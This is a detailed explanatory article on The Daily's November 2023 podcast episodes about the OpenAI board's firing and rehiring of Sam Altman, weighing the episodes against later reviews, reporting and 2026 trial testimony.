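# The Daily's November 2023 episodes on the firing and rehiring of Sam Altman at OpenAI

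## What happened at OpenAI and what The Daily broadcast

The Daily, the weekday news podcast of The New York Times, released two episodes in November 2023 about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within five days. The first episode, *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*, came out on 22 November and is a 28-minute conversation between the host, Michael Barbaro, and Cade Metz, who covers technology for the paper. The second, *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman*, came out on 24 November and is a rebroadcast of an interview Altman gave to another Times podcast two days before he was fired.

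Metz placed the ouster in the context of a dispute between two groups in artificial intelligence. Optimists expect AI to do great good, while pessimists fear that it could destroy humanity unless its makers build in safeguards. Metz gave this account without knowing the central fact, the board's reason for acting. Directors, lawyers and witnesses under oath have since supplied a good deal of evidence, so his account can now be checked.

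### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". In March 2019 it attached a for-profit company to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put the mission first.

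OpenAI responded by creating what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

The charity's directors kept control of the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial interest in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, as shareholders in an ordinary company usually can.

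Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board. Metz told Barbaro that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Microsoft had committed that much but had not yet paid all of it. GeekWire's *Microsoft's financial disclosures show how OpenAI is fueling growth* reports that Microsoft first officially disclosed the figure in late 2024, as "total funding commitments". A later filing, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, put the amount funded by 30 September 2025 at $11.6 billion. The unpaid money gave Microsoft more say over OpenAI's future in November 2023 than it would have had after paying in full.

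The nonprofit board had six members in mid-November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, and their seats were still empty. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

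### From 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November: The board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director, because he had not been candid with it. OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to stay on as an employee. He quit the same evening. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned as well.
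- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return, and talks with the board began.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The board turned him down and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.
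- Monday 20 November: Employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it.
- Tuesday 21 November: Talks went on through the day. Late in the evening OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board, as PBS reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023).
- Wednesday 22 November: The news reached the East Coast in the small hours. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, had the story in Fortune at 1:51 a.m. Eastern time. The Daily released its episode the same day.

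Accounts differ over whether Microsoft made its offer on Sunday or Monday because of time zones. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) is dated Sunday, 19 November, while *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023) reported the announcement at 3:46 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. In the post announcing the hiring, Nadella also said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear.

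The employee letter did more than anything else to bring Altman back. Fox Business, in *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, counted more than 500 signatures from a staff of roughly 770. By the end of Monday, 747 employees had signed, or 97 percent of the company, according to The Irish Times in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted Altman and Brockman back and every director replaced by independent ones. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* lists two examples of the kind of director they wanted, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, the former congressman who had recently left OpenAI's board. If the board refused, the employees might go to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for everyone.

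More than one version of the text circulated. Fox Business quoted the staff telling the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI". *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) quoted a blunter sentence, "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The complaints were the same in substance. Staff said that the directors had mishandled the firing, had not adequately supported their allegations about Altman, and had been "negotiating in bad faith" with the company's executives, as Fung reported in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit*.

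The letter also alleged that OpenAI's executives had urged the directors to resign for the sake of stability, and that the directors had replied that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the charge, and a company spokesperson's confirmation that the board had received the letter. The alleged reply would be bizarre at an ordinary business, but it was at least arguable under OpenAI's unusual structure, because the company's 2019 papers had warned investors that the mission might one day cost them their entire stake. The letter came from one side of the dispute, however, so it is weak evidence of what a director said or meant.

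Sutskever signed the letter even though it called on all the directors to resign and he was one of them. He wrote publicly on the Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. Murati, whom the board had picked to run the company three days earlier, also signed.

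Nearly all employees were prepared to threaten to leave, but it is uncertain how much their 747 signatures show about Altman himself. Employees also had money at stake, because the ouster had put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. And since Microsoft had offered to hire them all, with Altman in charge, the threat was less risky for them than a mass resignation normally would be.

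Investors also pushed for Altman's return, with Thrive Capital leading the effort. Some venture capitalists looked into legal action against the board. Within a day of Shear's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on him to step down. None of the investors could dismiss a director, but they and Microsoft could make it easy for the staff to leave. If the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of the company but had very little left to control.

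In the settlement, three of the four directors who had removed Altman gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats. Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, published that day, contains messages to staff in which Altman and Taylor announced an independent review of the events and a non-voting board observer for Microsoft. Altman also told employees that the company had not lost any of them.

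### "Inside the Coup at OpenAI"

The title takes a side, probably unintentionally, though the conversation itself is more even-handed. A coup is a seizure of power by people who have no right to it, but the nonprofit board had the legal right to change the chief executive. At a staff meeting on the day of the ouster, Sutskever had already rejected the accusation that it was a hostile takeover.

Metz began by portraying Altman as a man who voices both hope and fear about the technology he sells. Plenty of evidence outside the episode supports this portrayal. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI and signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He did both while running the company that had done the most to put AI into everyday use.

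After discussing Altman, Metz described the two camps, optimists and pessimists, who disagree about how to handle a technology that both believe is enormously powerful. OpenAI's own documents had included both the hope and the fear for years. In the 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AGI might solve problems on a planetary scale, then listed ways it might go badly wrong, including machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly. Four years later, Sutskever helped remove Altman, and Brockman resigned over the removal.

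Metz then applied the division between optimists and pessimists to the board, saying that it was "split in half" and that Sutskever broke the tie. This is consistent with the board's makeup. Three directors worked for OpenAI and three did not, and a three-to-three vote could not remove anyone. Once Sutskever joined the three outsiders, they had four of the six votes, and OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove another in writing, without a meeting or warning. Dividing the board into optimists and pessimists gives the same count only if Sutskever started on Altman's side and then switched.

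Metz named Sutskever, the director most central to the story, but not Helen Toner. Her membership was public, since OpenAI had listed her and the other three remaining directors in its announcement of the ouster. The omission makes the decision look more like one man's change of heart than it would if listeners knew about all four. Someone who knew the affair only from this episode would have had no reason to wonder what an outside director had seen of Altman's conduct or concluded from it.

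Metz admitted that he did not know why the board had fired Altman, and hardly anyone outside the board did. The directors had accused Altman in general terms of a lack of candor, without giving an example, and OpenAI's employees were complaining in writing that they had seen no proper evidence. Metz's description of two camps was therefore background rather than an explanation of the firing. It was consistent with other reporting that week. Hetzner and Ivanova cited Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who said Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to turn the technology into products and how to limit its potential harm to the public. Still, when listeners hear a conflict described at length and are then told that the cause is unknown, many will come away believing that the conflict was the cause.

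The rest of the conversation covered the revolt by investors and employees, up to the point where Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. Barbaro asked what it would mean for the technology to move there. That question was outdated by the time the episode came out, because OpenAI had announced the agreement for Altman's return the night before. Barbaro and Metz had recorded their conversation before the announcement, so the episode mentions it only in a postscript.

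The show notes were easier to update. In them, The New York Times reported that the board had "reversed course late last night", so they open with an outcome that the two speakers did not yet know. The phrase makes this outcome sound like a change of mind, when most of the directors responsible for the ouster were leaving the board. But the notes did link to a Times article on that overhaul of the board, and to another on how it had been "divided and feuding" before the ouster.

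Metz closed by saying that the technology would advance no matter who ended up in charge of it. That view did not depend on where Altman worked, and the week's events gave it some support. OpenAI's customers were already approaching Anthropic and Cohere, two rival AI developers, The Irish Times reported. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. If OpenAI had collapsed, much the same people would have continued much the same work for other employers, though a pessimist about AI would care most about how carefully they did it.

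### The Altman interview

The 59-minute episode of 24 November replayed an interview with Altman from Hard Fork, the Times's weekly technology podcast. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. They talked to Altman on 15 November, nine days after OpenAI's first developer conference, when he was still chief executive. Hard Fork released the interview earlier in the week of the crisis, as part of *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman*. The notes to that release describe Altman as the "former chief executive" and add, "Who knows what will happen next." He was on his way back to the job when The Daily replayed the interview.

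The Daily repeated the interview because Altman had set out his worldview in it. The New York Times told listeners that the interview would help explain why Altman had so soon become "a figure of controversy" within his own company. The Times was assuming that the controversy was about his view of AI. The recording can show what that view was in the week of the ouster, and it is useful because Altman was not yet defending himself against anyone. It contains no evidence about his dealings with the directors, the only thing the board had complained about.

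Altman argued for releasing AI systems gradually, a policy OpenAI had followed for some years. The reasoning is that people learn what a system is good for and where it fails by using it, and that schools, companies and governments need time to adjust to each version before a stronger one arrives. They would not have that time if a developer worked in secret and then released something very powerful all at once. The argument is also convenient for a company with products to sell, because it lets the company count each release as a contribution to safety. Altman held to it after his return, writing to staff on 29 November that people should experience AI and have a chance to shape it, and that "great products are the best way to do this."

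Altman kept to the position on regulation he had taken before the Senate in May, when he proposed government licenses for the most capable AI models and lighter treatment for smaller developers. He also discussed superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI systems that are much smarter than people under human control. In July 2023, OpenAI had set up a team to work on it and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever, who helped remove Altman two days after the interview, was one of the team's two leaders.

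Roose and Newton also raised the dispute between those who want AI to develop as fast as possible and those who want to slow it down. Altman placed himself "somewhere in the middle".

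## The reasons given at the time and the law firm's review

### The announcement and Metz's paraphrase

The board explained the ouster in two sentences of OpenAI's 17 November announcement. It said a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. The complaint was only about what Altman told the other directors, not about how fast or how carefully he was building AI.

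Metz told Barbaro, more loosely, that the board could no longer trust Altman to build AI for the benefit of humanity. This paraphrase loses the actual accusation, that Altman had not been straight with his own board, and suggests that the directors distrusted his intentions for AI. A chief executive who wants safe AI can still mislead his directors. Metz had combined the accusation with a later passage in the announcement, where the directors wrote that OpenAI existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity and that it needed new leadership. There is a sensible argument for combining them, since the nonprofit board's job was to keep the company to its mission, and directors cannot know whether the chief executive is keeping to it if they cannot rely on what he tells them.

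The directors' other remarks that weekend gave Metz some support. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast. In a signed memo to staff on Sunday night, all four remaining directors called the ouster "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and repeated their original complaint, writing that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The New York Times obtained the memo, and a contributor to the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* copied it out. The directors cited the mission as the reason candor mattered, but the fault they alleged was still a lack of candor.

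### The company memo and Shear's statement

Two senior people at OpenAI had by then denied that safety was the cause. The first was Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who wrote to staff on Saturday 18 November. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) has the full text. Lightcap said "definitively" that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

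Lightcap was not a director, and he told staff that the announcement had surprised the executives. He based his account on several conversations with the board over the following day. He was also trying to reassure employees and keep the business running, which gave him a strong reason to rule out fraud and safety failures quickly. But he was specific about what he ruled out, and the directors did not publicly correct him.

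Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, addressed the question more directly in a statement posted at 9:01 a.m. Universal Time on Monday 20 November, just after 1 a.m. in San Francisco (Shear, 2023). He wrote in a postscript, "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that" and that he would not have taken the job without its support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

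The word "specific" could mean that directors had no particular disagreement with Altman over safety but still worried about his general attitude to it, though the rest of the sentence makes that reading less plausible. Shear was also unlikely to hide a safety motive out of conviction, since he had publicly favored slowing work on advanced AI, as Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted. But he had a practical reason to play down such a motive, because he needed to keep Microsoft, the customers and a staff that built products.

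A bigger weakness is that Shear may have known little. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI the battle of the board*, a commentary written the day after the settlement, said that Shear could not get a full explanation from the board and threatened to quit if he didn't get one. Shear's postscript is therefore good evidence of what the directors told him when they offered him the job, but weaker evidence of each director's motives.

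Barbaro and Metz discussed Altman's move to Microsoft, which Nadella announced late on Sunday night, so both denials were already public when they recorded their conversation. Neither denial settled the matter, but together they were a reason to be cautious about attributing the firing to the split between optimists and pessimists.

### The Times's article on the divided board

Metz also worked that week on a print story, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, which the episode's notes link to. The New York Times published it on Tuesday 21 November. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* summarized it while employees were still pledging to leave for Microsoft, so it came out before that night's agreement on Altman's return. Barbaro and Metz also recorded the episode before the agreement, but it is uncertain whether they did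 so before the article came out. Even if they did, Metz was probably already gathering material for the article when he told Barbaro that he did not know the board's reason for firing Altman.

The article gives a much more specific account than the episode. The directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the vacant seats. The software developer Simon Willison called the article the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation". With three employees and three outsiders on the board, any new director could tip the balance, so neither side had much reason to accept the other's candidate. Reid Hoffman, whose departure in March 2023 created one of the vacancies, said publicly that he left because he had co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023),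 Altman had insisted that he go.

Metz and his co-authors also reported that Sutskever had come to doubt whether Altman was always honest with the board. They compared his frustration with events in 2021, when a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left to form Anthropic. The article also covered safety, and The Digital Speaker's *The OpenAI board ruptured ahead of Altman's ousting* lists doubts about Altman's honesty alongside doubts about whether he was putting expansion ahead of safety precautions. Readers of the print story got both explanations, while people who only listened to the episode mostly heard the one about safety.

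The story also covered the remark alleged in the employee letter, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Al-Sibai wrote in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that the Times's sources attributed it to Toner, during the talks over Altman's return. Mowshowitz thought that people had misrepresented her. He took her to mean that an OpenAI with Altman in full control of the board might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI at all, which is still a startling position for a director to take in a negotiation.

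### The quarrel over "Decoding Intentions"

Toner's dispute with Altman began with a research paper. In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she worked. The paper is mostly about governments, and examines how one party can use costly signals to convince another that it means what it says about AI. The executive summary defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down.

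The paper distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money into something like a testing facility at the start. It can take on installment costs, which fall due over time, such as continuing checks on a system. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it incurs up front but can partly recover later, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

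In one of the three case studies, on companies that make large language models, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that set out the model's risks and the testing it had gone through. Researchers thought well of it, but Toner and her co-authors argue that it was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors afraid of falling behind had tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google had set up a fast track for approving products. The paper also lists complaints against OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who labeled its data, and the ease with which users could bypass its safety controls.

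The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, which had given up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the paper as crediting Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

This is mild for public criticism, but it came from an OpenAI director and presented a rival as the better example. It also challenged Altman's case for gradual release, because Toner and her co-authors described a release that had made other companies hurry. So there was a real disagreement about safety on the board, or at least between these two members.

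Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. The Times had seen the email, and Mowshowitz quoted the relevant passages. Altman thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating the data the company had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Senior leaders at OpenAI, including Sutskever, later discussed whether she should leave the board.

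Mowshowitz thought the reprimand alone was serious, since a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission should tolerate debate about that mission. One of his readers replied that no board would accept a member criticizing the organization in public, especially one who could raise her objections in the boardroom. Others answered that directors of a charity may properly speak up when they think it is straying from its purpose. Both sides have a point, and OpenAI's structure made the disagreement worse because Altman was worrying about damage to a company, as chief executives do, while Toner sat on the board of a charity whose duty was to the public.

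Altman's next actions bear more directly on candor. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported on 8 December that he had approached directors individually and, according to several people, misrepresented the other directors' views by suggesting they agreed Toner should resign. One of these people said Altman had told some directors that McCauley thought Toner obviously had to go. The Star carried the same story as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). The Decoder, summarizing a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, reported that the directors discovered the misrepresentation when they compared notes. It also reported that Altman conceded his approach had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

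Removing Toner would have left three OpenAI employees and two outsiders on the board, so the employees could have chosen new directors if they voted together. These accounts came from anonymous sources, some of whom probably sided with the directors. If the accounts are right, they give the phrase "not consistently candid" a concrete meaning it lacked in November. They also show how a dispute could begin with safety, over a paper about the effects of releasing ChatGPT, and lead to a firing over honesty, because Altman allegedly told directors untrue things about each other.

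### The WilmerHale review

Shear had promised in his post that within 30 days he would hire an independent investigator who would "generate a full report", but he left before he could do so. The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, nine days after Altman formally resumed his job. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and others they found themselves.

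The committee announced the result on 8 March 2024 in a summary of about 400 words. According to the summary, as OpenAI published it, the central finding was that a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman caused the ouster. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale also ruled out OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as causes. These findings closely match Lightcap's memo of four months earlier, but they rest on much better evidence, because WilmerHale could question the former directors and read documents from the time. They are also the most direct contradiction of the idea that the board fired Altman for moving too fast.

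WilmerHale's findings on the old board's conduct were mixed. The firm concluded that the November announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, so the complaint about Altman's candor was not a pretext. It also found that the directors acted within their broad discretion and believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, but did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. They rushed the decision and did not warn important stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns.

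The four directors had a reason for their haste, though not a good enough one. According to The Decoder, they agreed to act quickly and by surprise because they believed Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Their majority was fragile, and Sutskever abandoned it within three days. In November, one of Mowshowitz's readers suggested the obvious alternative of calling all six directors together and hearing Altman out before voting. That would have been fairer, and it might well have left Altman in charge.

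The important finding for Altman is that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not fully clear him, because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it, and WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had done so. The summary also contains no finding on whether Altman had been candid. Its statement that the announcement accurately set out the directors' reasons means only that the directors believed them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI the board expands*, nonetheless described the investigation as having found no wrongdoing anywhere.

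The summary is hard to assess because it is so short. It does not describe any incident that damaged the directors' trust, or mention Toner's paper or Altman's conversations about her seat. The committee did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the lawyers had, how they weighed it, or what they understood by "product safety". The summary also came from WilmerHale's client, the committee, which released it after the firm briefed its members.

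The client, OpenAI's new board, also had an interest in the outcome. It existed because of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to go would have meant reversing that deal and perhaps facing another staff revolt. This does not make the findings false. D'Angelo, one of the board's three members, had voted to remove Altman, and a review written simply to please Altman would probably not have upheld the accuracy of the announcement that accused him. But the new board most needed the conclusions that mattered most to the company's stability, that safety was not the issue and that Altman could stay.

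The board drew a firmer conclusion than the summary required. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," said Bret Taylor, its chair. Altman regained his seat as a director, Gerut (2024) reported that day in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Three people from outside the company joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created a committee on mission and strategy, and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which let staff report concerns without going through the chief executive. Mowshowitz thought Altman was firmly back in control of OpenAI, though he noted that the new directors had no known strong ties to Altman.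 He was more troubled that, as far as he could tell, none of them had technical knowledge of AI or any record of views on its safety.

Taylor held to this position in May 2024, when Toner gave her first long account of the ouster in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes his statement that the board was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He cited the WilmerHale review and the staff's near-unanimous call for Altman's return. The employees' support was real, but few of them could have known what Altman had been telling the directors.

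## What Sutskever, Toner and other insiders later said

Much of the detailed evidence about the ouster comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit. By the time the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, Musk had a rival AI company, xAI, and was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI. Doubts about Altman's honesty helped Musk's case, so Musk's lawyers extensively questioned the people who had fired Altman.

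These witnesses testified under oath, OpenAI's lawyers could also question them, and some of their claims are based on messages and memos from the time. But they had all taken part in the original dispute.

### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025 Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial. A contributor to the forum LessWrong posted much of it as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever said he had discussed his concerns about Altman with the three outside directors, who then asked him to collect evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who had asked whether Sutskever had screenshots.

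On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said, "Termination." He sent the memo to the three outsiders using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

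The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation gave a figure of about 70 pages. The two numbers probably don't conflict, because the 52 pages are a single court exhibit, the memo about Altman, whereas The New Yorker was describing a wider dossier. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman, which may account for some of the difference. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by another senior researcher, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

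In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year". He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. He testified similarly at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence, but this may conflate two things. According to the deposition, he thought about removing Altman for a year and compiled the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, like the deposition, refers to a year of thinking about his concerns.

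In the episode, Metz presented Sutskever as a scientist who had grown afraid of AI and whose vote broke a tie. But Toner testified that one starting point for the ouster was Sutskever coming to her with his worries, so he was among the first to act. Sutskever said he had not talked to her often before then.

The parts of Sutskever's memo that the lawyers went through with him hardly mention fear of AI. His headings included "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". In one section he accused Altman of telling him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Someone with no worries about AI could have made these complaints about Altman's management.

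Sutskever did connect Altman's behavior to safety, however. He told the jury that it did not help OpenAI toward "any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among those goals. As co-leader of the superalignment team, he also had more reason than most to care who ran the company. The episode was right that he worried about the technology, but his case against Altman was about trust.

The memo relied heavily on Murati, which was a serious weakness. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots. She had also passed on a claim from Lightcap that Altman had lost his earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever did not check this with Lightcap. Nor did he ask Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired him. "It didn't occur to me," Sutskever said. He had suggested people in the memo for the directors to talk to, but he did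 not know whether they had.

Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the removal process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His account fits WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, but almost all of them threatened to leave. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified he signed the employee letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

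Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations, though at the time his public regret could easily have been taken as an admission that he had been wrong about Altman. In 2025 he confirmed that the words on the memo's first page had been his view, and he did so again before the jury in 2026. He had misjudged how the firing would affect OpenAI.

Money is another possible explanation, since OpenAI's collapse would have made Sutskever's shares worthless. He said he had not been concerned about losing them, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. By 2026 he had strong financial reasons to want OpenAI to do well and no obvious reason to help Musk, which makes his testimony against Altman more believable.

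Sutskever also said in the deposition that, over the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever remembered being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

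The merger talks with Anthropic are some of the best evidence for the episode's division of the board into camps, at least for the outside directors. They were willing to consider giving OpenAI to a rival that Toner had just praised for its caution. But they also urgently needed someone to run OpenAI, so the talks don't prove that they fired Altman in order to hand the company over. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, hinted at a closer link by asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and about that organization's ties to Anthropic's founders. Sutskever knew of this only vaguely. He doesn't fit well into a camp of pessimists, because he opposed the merger and had disliked Toner's praise of Anthropic.

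### Toner's account

Toner gave her side at length on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said Altman could always explain away a single incident, but in the end all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling" them.

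The jury saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said there had been "no one single cause", only a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Such a charge is hard to prove or disprove, so its strength depends largely on the incidents she described.

One was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the interview. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated this under oath, adding that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance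 of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not an impartial witness, but she and Toner agree that the board was not told beforehand. By several accounts OpenAI did not expect the launch to be a big deal, so its failure to tell the board may have been thoughtless rather than secretive.

Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, as Silicon UK reported. The fund held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman said in court that he had never received any money from it. He explained that he had held the general partner's position, which gives control of a fund, only temporarily, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, Lopatto (2026)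 reported in a live blog for The Verge. These statements address whether he profited from the fund, but not Toner's complaint that he hadn't told the board he owned it.

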